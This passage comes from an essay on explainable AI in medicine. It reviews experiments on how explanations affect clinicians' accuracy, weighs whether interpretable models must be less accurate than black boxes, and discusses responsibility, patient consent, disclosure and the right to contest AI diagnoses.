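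*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) shows the same variation in a larger group. They asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images. The dermatologists first saw the AI's diagnosis and later saw the same images with an explanation that named the suspicious features and showed where they were. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but statistically significant gain. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain may have come from looking at each image twice. Nicolson and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness.

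Specialists may gain less from explanations because they need less help. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues found that explanations made doctors who were not radiologists more accurate (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). Nicolson and colleagues note that the radiologists in that study did not improve significantly. But the benefit came with correct advice, and the mammography experiment suggests that the least experienced readers also lose the most accuracy when advice is wrong. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive could therefore help less expert doctors when the advice is correct and mislead them when it is wrong.

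### Can the doctor check the explanation?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, clinicians' opinions of the system and their measured performance both improved when explanations showed similar cases or named medical concepts. Feature attributions, including heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

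Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile. Their review describes the studies without combining their results into an average effect. They rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, because a few people's habits could determine the result. After reading the full papers, they excluded 90 because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

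The type of explanation can't be the whole answer, since heat maps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists and similar scans did little for the sonographers. It may matter more whether the user can check the explanation against the patient. Dermatologists already look for the features that Chanda and colleagues' system named, so they could see whether a mole had an irregular border. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and aren't trained to judge it by eye, so they had no easy way to tell whether a scan was a good match. The intensive care doctors saw which inputs had influenced a dose but couldn't use this to check the dose, and some said the inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

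This remains a hypothesis, because none of these teams varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also shows that an explanation can be checkable in principle and still fail to help. The clinicians could have seen that bone density was irrelevant, but they needed to realise that the highlighting indicated a problem with the model rather than something about the patient.

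In most of these experiments, the explanations barely slowed clinicians down. Radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study spent between 10 and 11 seconds on each X-ray with or without a heat map. The intensive care doctors took 83 seconds per patient with an explanation and 79 without one. That is convenient for a busy hospital, but since checking an explanation should take time, it may also mean that clinicians were only glancing at them.

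Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a larger benefit, but it took more time. Eight professional scorers marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings with help from either a black-box AI or a version that showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it. When scorers marked a recording themselves and then reviewed their work with the transparent version, their median performance was about 30% better than with the black box. Most still preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster. The size of the gain is uncertain with only eight scorers, and the gain may have come from seeing the AI's confidence rather than the signals that influenced it.

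### Making doctors think first

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage automation bias but think designers can reduce the risk. They recommend cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgment so that the user has to think. For example, software could make a doctor wait 30 seconds or enter her own diagnosis before it shows its advice. They also suggest showing several recommendations instead of one. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists similarly read each image before switching on the software's marks.

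Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. Half of the participants gave a diagnosis first, and half saw the AI's first. Both groups then had a second chance to answer, and their final accuracy was about the same. But among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues call such people deferential and recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The label is not entirely fair, because it would also apply to a physician who could not have diagnosed the difficult cases alone. The recommendation is still reasonable, since asking for a diagnosis first did not make the final answers less accurate.

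There is less support for showing several recommendations. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to follow bad advice. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they adopted it between 63% and 80% of the time, at least twice as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 had ranked the five by likelihood, and an unranked list might work differently, but a long list can look thorough without forcing clinicians to think.

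Physicians may think more carefully about a definite recommendation than about less prescriptive advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six difficult treatment decisions with imperfect AI advice. Always following the AI's recommendations would have led to the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

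Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations helped because they prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, advice can improve a decision even when the doctor rejects it, and counting how often doctors follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice would miss part of its value. The result is also some evidence against the fear that doctors will simply obey a system that tells them what to do. But these physicians were specialists making the kind of decision they make at work, and the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did largely obey.

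### Decisions on a screen and patients in a hospital

Most of these experiments used images or written cases on a computer, so clinicians could not examine the patient, repeat a blood test or watch how a treatment worked. At a real bedside, they could check some explanations more thoroughly but would have less time to read them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* came a little closer to practice by using a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, with both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice, so the advice influenced them in this more realistic setting too.

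None of the experiments measured whether explanations made patients healthier. Ud Din and colleagues' review covered whether clinicians understood, trusted and preferred an explanation, whether they could act on it, and whether it affected their decisions, but not whether patients' health improved. The randomised trials in Copenhagen and Sweden involved real patients, but neither compared the same software with and without explanations. A gain of three or five percentage points on a set of test images could mean earlier treatment for some patients, or it could disappear once doctors order the follow-up tests they would have ordered anyway.

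## Must an understandable model be less accurate?

A hospital could avoid the problems of post hoc explanations by using a model that people can follow without one. People on both sides often assume that such a model would be less accurate, and London's charge of "lethal prejudice" is persuasive only where that is true. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated its 2016 programme on explainable AI with a graph of this supposed trade-off. Rudin points out that the graph's axes have no units and that it isn't based on any data.

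### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes the claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or creatinine. Once developers have prepared such data carefully, she says, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In one of her examples, which uses data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

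A readable model can even be more accurate, because people can notice its faults and correct them. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin recalls predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from records dating back to the nineteenth century. Complex algorithms did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could comment on a logistic regression, and their feedback helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions.

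A long list of inputs also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With 15 inputs it is 14%. This matters less when software copies the values from the patient's record.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would let companies sell black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. London could accept either rule, since neither sacrifices accuracy. But the first rule has no effect until somebody builds the interpretable model, and it does not cover cases where that model is slightly worse.

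Building one can be difficult. To find a good list of rules, a program looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one error per 100 cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, so older programs such as CART, from 1984, added one condition at a time and could miss the best combination. Rudin therefore thinks it is unfair to compare a CART tree with a modern neural network and conclude that decision trees are inaccurate.

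### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set of good models is

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the most accurate model, and θ is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to ignore. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can follow.

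Rudin expects the set of about equally accurate models to be large when the data are noisy, as patient records are. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly. A very flexible model fits chance patterns in the training data and then does worse on new patients, so developers have to restrict it. Many of the restricted models are about equally accurate, and an even simpler formula can often approximate one of them.

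*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which some simpler model must be nearly as accurate as the best one, but a hospital can't easily tell whether its data meet these assumptions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different algorithms as a practical check. If they perform about equally well, a simple model that matches them is more likely to exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a complex model's good test score doesn't show that the complexity was necessary.

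The simple model may still be less accurate. If θ allows one extra error per 100 people, a screening programme for 100,000 could make 1,000 more errors.

### How the models compare on patient records

Recent results mostly support Rudin, provided that the interpretable model is flexible enough. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used what staff recorded in the first two hours, excluding laboratory results, to predict which emergency patients doctors would admit to hospital. Their interpretable model was a sum of curves, like the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia. They tested it on 77,481 visits from a later period than the training data.

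The interpretable model had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.821 for a black box made of boosted decision trees and 0.742 for logistic regression. The black box's advantage over the interpretable model was statistically significant but tiny. However, the models predicted what doctors at one hospital had decided, which may differ from what the patients needed.

Logistic regression did much worse because it assumes that each input's effect follows a straight line. Each extra year of age, for example, has to add the same amount to the score. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against classical interpretable models when relationships are highly nonlinear. That advice is sound for logistic regression, but a model that fits a curve to each input's effect avoids much of the problem, and people can still read it.

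A scorecard is simpler still. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that produces many scorecards of about equal accuracy so that doctors can choose among them. One scorecard uses 15 facts from a patient's first day in intensive care. Being over 80 adds 13 points, for example, and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk of dying in hospital, and 67 points means a 50% risk.

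On patients from other hospitals, a 15-input scorecard had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.871 for APACHE IV, an established score with 142 inputs. But APACHE IV predicted too many deaths. Among women, about 72 died for every 100 it predicted, while the scorecard's prediction was almost exactly right. Zhu and colleagues also compared their scorecards with machine learning methods on the original hospital's patients. They describe the scorecards' performance as on par with black boxes, although a random forest with about a million parameters had the highest AUROC.

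Three systematic reviews compare machine learning with regression across many published models. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* covers patients whose bowels are not clean enough for the examination. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers stroke patients who do badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers leaks from the surgical join after stomach cancer surgery.

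| Outcome predicted | Average AUROC, mostly or only regression | Average AUROC, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poor bowel preparation | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Poor recovery after stroke treatment | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Leak after stomach surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 |

Machine learning did better in the stomach surgery comparison, but that result rests on two machine learning models and four regressions, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the stroke review, machine learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and regressions from 0.78 to 0.87. These averages are weaker evidence than the emergency department study because the models in each column used data from different patients.

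In other cases, a black box is more accurate. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) reports that boosted trees were better than a readable score at predicting which patients would fall. The readable score was still substantially better than the tool already in use, so the hospital could improve its predictions without a black box.

The newest opaque models for tables are large neural networks that developers train on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives one its past records as a prompt, and the network predicts new patients' risks without further training. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three of these networks with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. One network, TabPFN-3.5,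 predicted risks about as close to the true risks as the regression did in 44 of the 48 main scenarios, and closer in the other four. Each of those four scenarios had only 200 patients, about six of whom had the outcome.

Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random. Each network was clearly closer to the truth in 25% to 38% of the scenarios where it ran, mostly those with few patients and many inputs, and clearly further away in none. Opaque models may therefore have an advantage for rare diseases. The study measured calibration rather than how well the models ranked patients, and it used a wide margin for calling two models equivalent.

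### Images and text

Rudin's explanation also implies that simple models should struggle when the data are not noisy. She says this is the case in most image recognition, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. A huge network can keep improving on such a task, and she accepts that these networks dominate both image recognition and language.

Medical images do not fit neatly into either group. A pacemaker on an X-ray is like the chair, but two masses may look alike on a mammogram even though only one is cancer. So her theory can't predict which scans an interpretable model could read well. Grote notes that the breakthrough studies in which AI matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he doubts that a regression or a decision tree could perform as well as the best networks.

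Developers can sometimes turn text into a table and fit an understandable model to it, as Rudin's New York team did with dispatchers' notes. But if a language model extracts the facts from a doctor's notes, part of the calculation is again a black box. A scorecard also can't replace software such as MAI-DxO, which asks questions and proposes diagnoses that nobody listed beforehand.

### Is a network that compares pictures understandable?

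For images, Rudin favours networks that imitate how an expert explains a classification. A birdwatcher might say that a bird is a sparrow because its head and throat look like a sparrow's. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and others built a network that works in a similar way:

1. Ordinary deep layers turn each part of the image into a set of numbers.
2. During training, the network picks out prototypes, which are parts of training images that are typical of each class.
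3. For a new image, it calculates how similar the image's parts are to each prototype.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

A prototype network's score for class c is Σ wⱼ sⱼ(x), where sⱼ(x) is the similarity of image x to prototype j and wⱼ is that prototype's weight for the class. A user can see the matching parts of the image and the prototypes side by side. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes developers derived them from.

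Grote examines a medical version, built by Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues to judge whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of masses on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Radiologists who judged the same kind of images had an AUROC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote says it is unclear how an ordinary deep network would have compared, so the study can't show how much the interpretable design reduced accuracy, if at all.

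Building the explanation into the network's last layers differs in one important way from adding it afterwards: the similarities are actual terms in the sum that produces the score. But the deep layers still determine what counts as similar, and nobody can follow how they do it. A radiologist may see that the network matched a mass to an earlier cancer without knowing whether it compared their ragged edges or their brightness.

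That is still useful to an auditor, who would immediately notice if a prototype was a hospital's printed label, but probably wouldn't notice if the network was matching blur or contrast.

Another design, BagNets, avoids part of this problem by scoring small patches of an image separately and adding up the scores. A heat map of the patches then shows exactly how much each one contributed. Grote reports that BagNets came close to the best deep networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They may be less accurate when a diagnosis depends on comparing distant parts of an image, such as the two lungs.

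### Grote's doubts

Grote calls regressions and decision trees strongly interpretable, though a tree with enough branches can become impossible to follow. He calls hybrids such as prototype networks moderately interpretable, and thinks only hybrids have a realistic chance of competing with the best image models. But he doubts that prototypes would work as well where medicine lacks clear diagnostic criteria, and notes that nobody had shown that prototypes reduce clinicians' errors more than post hoc explanations do.

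Grote treats the dispute over accuracy as empirical. A new type of network could beat every interpretable model on some task tomorrow, and hospitals would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. He would still prefer a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that is excellent in some conditions and terrible in others.

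Interpretable models do not always perform more consistently than complex ones. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, yet its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. When DeGrave's team tested COVID-19 models at new hospitals, simpler models lost as much accuracy as complex ones. Ebrahim found that neither the networks nor the regressions stayed calibrated when the share of patients with the outcome changed, though adjusting them with data from 500 local patients largely fixed this. Simplicity makes some faults easier to find, but a hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

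### Could a less accurate model be better for patients?

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept for the sake of argument that interpretable models are less accurate. They argue that patients may still do better with an interpretable model, because the result depends on what clinicians do with the model's output. People sometimes reject good advice from an algorithm, especially if they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque, and patients don't benefit from advice that doctors ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' dislike of black boxes is only a prejudice, it gives developers a reason to build models that doctors will use.

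Hatherley and colleagues also argue that some clinicians care less about accuracy than London supposes. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologists would then judge themselves. They conclude that always putting accuracy first could itself be a lethal prejudice. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that the interpretable model is always better, and London objects only to a blanket preference for it, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

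A simple calculation shows what their argument requires. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no diagnosis. A clinician alone is right 80% of the time, a black box 90% and an interpretable model 87%, and the clinician's errors are independent of the software's. When the two agree, the clinician keeps the answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician has to choose. If c is the clinician's accuracy, a is the software's and s is the share of disagreements that the clinician settles correctly, then

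team accuracy = ca + [c(1 − a) + a(1 − c)] × s

| Per 1,000 patients | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 696 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 26 |
| They disagree | 260 | 278 |
| Team right if the clinician settles half of disagreements correctly | 850 | 835 |
| Team right if the clinician settles three quarters correctly | 915 | about 905 |
| Right if the clinician always follows the software | 900 | 870 |

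If the clinician can't tell when to trust the black box and sides with it in half of disagreements, the team is right 85% of the time. With the interpretable model, the team is right 90.5% of the time if understanding the model helps the clinician settle three quarters of disagreements correctly, and 83.5% of the time if it doesn't help and the clinician settles only half correctly.

Hatherley and colleagues can therefore be right, but a clinician who always followed the black box would be right 90% of the time. To beat that with the interpretable model, the clinician would have to settle more than about 73% of disagreements correctly. Always following the interpretable model would settle only 63% correctly, so the clinician would have to recognise many of its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

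That might happen with Zhu and colleagues' scorecard, which adds 11 points for very low urine output. A doctor whose patient has been on dialysis for years would expect little urine, and may decide that those points exaggerate the danger. Without them, a score of 50 falls to 39 and the predicted risk falls from 12.7% to 4.7%. With a black box, she would not know how much the urine output had counted. But she could also overcorrect, since kidney failure is itself dangerous.

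Assuming independent errors may make the interpretable model look better than it is in practice, because cases that are difficult for the clinician tend to be difficult for the software too. Suppose that both are wrong for 80 patients in 1,000 instead of 26. They then agree on the right answer for 750 and disagree on 170. If the clinician settles three quarters of those disagreements correctly, the total is about 878 right answers, fewer than the 900 from always following the black box. To match the black box, the clinician would have to settle 88% of them correctly.

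The experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume such a large improvement in judgment. In the fetal ultrasound study, explanations that matched parts of a scan to earlier scans, much as prototypes do, did not significantly improve accuracy or appropriate reliance. Most of the other experiments added explanations to an existing model, so they did not test whether doctors do better with a slightly less accurate model that they can follow completely. A hospital could test this by giving some doctors the interpretable model and others the black box, then counting how often each group is right when doctor and software disagree.

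## Do responsibility, consent and fairness require explanations?

Suppose a black box has passed every test London asks for, and no interpretable model is as accurate. Some people would still want reasons for its outputs. A doctor has to answer for how she uses those outputs, a patient has to agree to the treatment, and someone refused a scarce treatment may want to know why. Further proof of accuracy doesn't obviously meet any of these needs.

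### Is the doctor justified?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people often want interpretable algorithms as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, but then treat interpretability as the problem to solve rather than as one possible solution. She recommends asking what an explanation is meant to achieve and whether there is another way to achieve it. In a hospital, doctors need to be justified in acting on an output and to know what to do when they disagree with it, and somebody has to be able to detect discrimination.

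Knowing what caused an output is different from having a good reason to believe it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, repeats her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. A reliabilist would say that the software's test results give the doctor a reason to believe its next output, and that a complete list of its weights would add little.

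That reason supports a belief about the patient, which is only part of a decision about treatment. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient, Hannah, who would hate one treatment because it would stop her doing something she loves. Even an accurate statistic about the treatment can't establish that it is right for her. Holm rightly concludes from this that doctors need more than validation. But the doctor couldn't learn what Hannah loves from an explanation of the output either, and would have to ask her.

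### Can anyone detect discrimination?

A model can perform well overall but poorly for one group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and 100 of them belong to an ethnic minority. A model detects the disease in 830 of the 900 majority patients and 70 of the 100 minority patients. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses 30% of the minority patients and only 8% of the others. Anyone with the results can find this difference by calculating sensitivity separately for each group, without knowing how the model works.

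*The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed, although its designers had tried to keep race out of it. The algorithm used past health care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients had historically received less care. A feature attribution for one patient might have listed earlier bills and diagnoses, which would have looked reasonable. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

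Testing how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, so an audit has to compare outputs with what the hospital cares about, in this case illness. Quinn and colleagues argue that a transparent model at least gives people a chance to notice a bias. In this case, the fact that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict costs revealed the bias, but a company can publish that fact about a black box too.

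Audits by group also have limits. If the test data include only 10 minority patients with the disease and the model finds 7, its true sensitivity for that group could be from about 35% to 93%. Auditors also can't compare groups that the hospital doesn't record. Blackman and Veerapen point out that unrepresentative data harm explainable models as much as unexplainable ones, and that explaining a model doesn't improve the data it learned from. Explanations may still suggest which groups to check, as they suggested which parts of the COVID-19 X-rays to edit.

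### What if the doctor and the machine disagree?

Reliability figures offer less help with disagreements. Take the earlier example of a clinician who is right 80% of the time, a black box that is right 90% of the time, and independent errors. If c is the clinician's accuracy and a is the software's, then

P(software is right | they disagree) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

This comes to about 69%. Out of 1,000 patients, the two disagree about 260, and the software is right about 180 of them. A clinician who knows only these figures should follow the software, but she will be wrong about the other 80. To do better, she needs information that distinguishes those 80 from the 180.

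Sometimes a clinician who disagrees with the software needs only a list of its inputs. If she disagrees because of something the patient has just told her that the software didn't have, she has a reason to trust her own judgment. If the software already had that information, her reason is weaker, and she can change the entry and rerun the software to see how much it mattered. This doesn't work with an image, because the input is the whole picture. A heat map may help her there, for example when the highlighted spot is plainly a harmless scar.

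*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) presents a harder, imaginary case. A 75-year-old arrives with sudden breathlessness, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Clots in the lung kill up to 30% of untreated patients, but small ones may not need treatment. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, so blood thinners are risky. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give none and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question.

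Pozzi and colleagues consider three general rules for such disagreements and find problems with each:

- Dr. Parker could defer to the AI. But it performs no better than clinicians do, and it may know nothing of the patient's fears.
- She could overrule it. Many guidelines say that a doctor must be able to do this, without saying when she should. If she does it every time, the hospital gains nothing from the software.
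- She could ask another physician, as the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend. The two doctors can exchange reasons, but a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and the second doctor may suggest a third treatment.

The last rule would also be expensive, since it would require 260 second opinions for every 1,000 patients in the numerical example. It would still miss the 20 patients about whom the clinician and the software are both wrong.

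Pozzi and colleagues think a disagreement can be useful even if neither view prevails. Dr. Parker might reconsider and compromise on a short course of blood thinners. Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since imperfect recommendations seemed to make physicians think again. But the compromise isn't automatically safer, because a short course still exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding. Dr. Parker can't tell whether that risk is worth taking unless she knows how heavily the AI weighed the earlier bleed.

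The argument for explaining individual outputs is strongest here, because the clinician needs a reason that concerns this patient, and the test record can't provide one. Current explanation methods don't reliably provide one either. In the experiments with clinicians, explanations seldom helped them recognise a wrong output, and Pozzi and colleagues themselves say that post hoc explanations are no panacea.

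### Who answers for an error?

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) divides accountability into legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. One of Agyei's cases, the Epic sepsis model, shows why the distinction is useful. A doctor should answer for how she responded to an alert, a hospital for installing the model without checking it on its own patients, and Epic for measuring accuracy against billing codes. Assigning these duties does not require an explanation of any single alert. Agyei argues that hospitals and companies often fail to assign them clearly, and proposes specifying in advance who monitors a system, who investigates incidents, and who informs and compensates patients.

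The doctor is in the most awkward position. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes what could happen in court. If the doctor followed an unexplained output and the patient was harmed, she can say that the output seemed reasonable, but the patient's lawyer will answer that the injury proves it wasn't. If she rejected a correct output, she can't say what seemed wrong with it. Other authors fear that doctors will follow the machine to protect themselves.

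Blackman and Veerapen reply that good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes, so a court should judge whether the doctor decided reasonably. She should have weighed the software's output against the examination, the history and the other tests, and she can explain how she did that. This argument is convincing when she has other evidence, but less so when the software finds a pattern that no human can see in a heart tracing. Her defence then depends on the software's test record, and much of the responsibility ought to pass to whoever vouched for it.

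An explanation can also add to a doctor's liability. In another argument in the review, two equally well-tested models make identical errors, but the doctor could interpret only one of the models. If she seems more accountable for that model's error, interpretability matters to accountability, but partly because it exposes her to more blame. A hospital that displayed explanations like the bone-density highlights in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could blame its doctors for missing a warning that most doctors would miss.

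After an error, investigators want to know what produced the output, but Babic and colleagues warn that a post hoc explanation may mislead them. One legal author in Blackman and Veerapen's review expects court experts to ask for other evidence, including the model's parameters, training and validation data, clinical tests and regulatory approval, and perhaps to audit the system themselves.

Investigators can also rerun software on the same case with one input corrected, such as the mixed-up lactate result, which they can't do with a doctor. They can do this only if the hospital has kept the inputs and somebody has kept that version of the software. The hospital should also keep the original explanation, because it is good evidence of what the doctor saw, even if it is poor evidence of what the model did.

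### Can a patient consent to treatment on an unexplained output?

Quinn and colleagues argue that a patient who receives a bare decision can't discuss the reasoning behind it, and so can't give properly informed consent. Blackman and Veerapen compare such a patient with one who has an illness of unknown cause, or a diagnosis the doctor reached by ruling out everything else. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Few people think these patients are unable to consent to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard.

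Blackman and Veerapen overlook the difference between the cause of a disease and the grounds for diagnosing it. A doctor who can't say why a patient's blood pressure is high can still show her the readings. If he reached a diagnosis by ruling out other diseases, he can list the tests he used. With a black box, he may understand the disease and still be unable to say why the software flagged this patient. A closer comparison is a laboratory test that the doctor can't explain but whose error rates he knows. Patients agree to treatment based on such tests every day, which supports Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion better than their own example does.

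Treatment recommendations are harder. Sune Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the options for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. It lists the side effects but gives no reason why this operation would do more good than the alternatives. Holm thinks the doctor then can't deliberate properly with the patient, even if the system is very accurate.

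Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor who has other knowledge of the disease can use it to explain his recommendation. A doctor who has none, they argue, couldn't judge the machine's explanation either, so he would have to rely on the test record anyway. This second argument overlooks the patient, who may be able to judge something the doctor can't, such as whether a longer life is worth the pain of the treatment.

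Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, hold that a medical decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits her values and she can see that it does. They argue that black boxes make this harder, but that making the algorithm transparent doesn't solve the problem. Knowing that tumour size contributed 40% to the algorithm's output and age 20% wouldn't help a woman decide whether a lower risk of recurrence is worth losing both breasts. She needs to know the likely results of each option, how certain they are, and what the developers designed the system to maximise. A company can supply all of this for a black box.

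Without that information, a patient may face what Gerdes (2025) calls double paternalism, in which she follows a doctor who is following a machine he doesn't understand.

### Telling patients that AI was involved

Many patients don't know that software had any part in their diagnosis. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) imagines a doctor who reports that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later, the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that American law should require doctors to disclose an algorithm's role in a diagnosis.

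Rodriguez starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. Courts already treat who makes a judgment, and in what role, as important when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez would extend this to software through an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would apply when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision rather than serving as a background tool. The rule wouldn't require a technical explanation, and it wouldn't give patients a veto over AI or a right to be treated only by humans. Rodriguez suggests introducing it through professional guidance, hospital policy, product labels and decision aids for patients.

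The proposal is modest and would reduce accuracy little, if at all. Its weak point is deciding when software counts as a meaningful participant. In the Swedish mammography trial, it surely was one for a woman whose image it had marked. It is less clear whether it was one for a woman whose low score meant that only one radiologist read her mammogram, and found it normal. If hospitals avoid the problem by telling every patient that AI was used, the notice may become one more form that patients sign without reading. Even a patient who reads it learns only that AI was involved, and still needs to know how much to trust it.

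### The right to contest a diagnosis

A patient who knows that AI was involved may want to challenge the result. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to do this effectively, and that this ability should determine what information they receive. They identify four kinds of information, and the right-hand column gives examples of how a patient might use each.

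| Information about | What a patient could object to |
|---|---|
| The system's use of data | It relied on a blood test that belonged to somebody else |
| Its possible biases | It misses more cancers in people with her skin colour |
| Its performance | A biopsy would be more reliable |
| The division of labour between system and staff | No doctor looked at the scan |

In a later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), they turn these into 14 specific requirements. They regard contestability as less demanding than many versions of explainability, and think it needn't make a system less accurate. None of the objections in the table depends on knowing how the model combined its inputs. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm go further and argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

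A patient needs more than information to show that a diagnosis is wrong, because that depends on what is happening in her body. She also needs another test or another doctor. In a 2024 lecture, Søren Holm accordingly listed a right to a second opinion alongside the right to contest, as well as a right to refuse AI and receive care only from humans. Patients who refuse AI could be worse off if screening finds more cancers with it than without it, as happened in the Swedish trial. This is no reason to deny the right, since patients may already refuse treatments that would help them, but a hospital should tell them what they would be giving up.

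### Who gets the dialysis machine?

Explanations matter more when deciding who receives something scarce, which is why Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing dialysis machines. If a model predicted the extent of patients' kidney damage to decide who gets a machine, they would want it to be interpretable from the outset, with procedures and reasons fixed in advance, even if it were less accurate.

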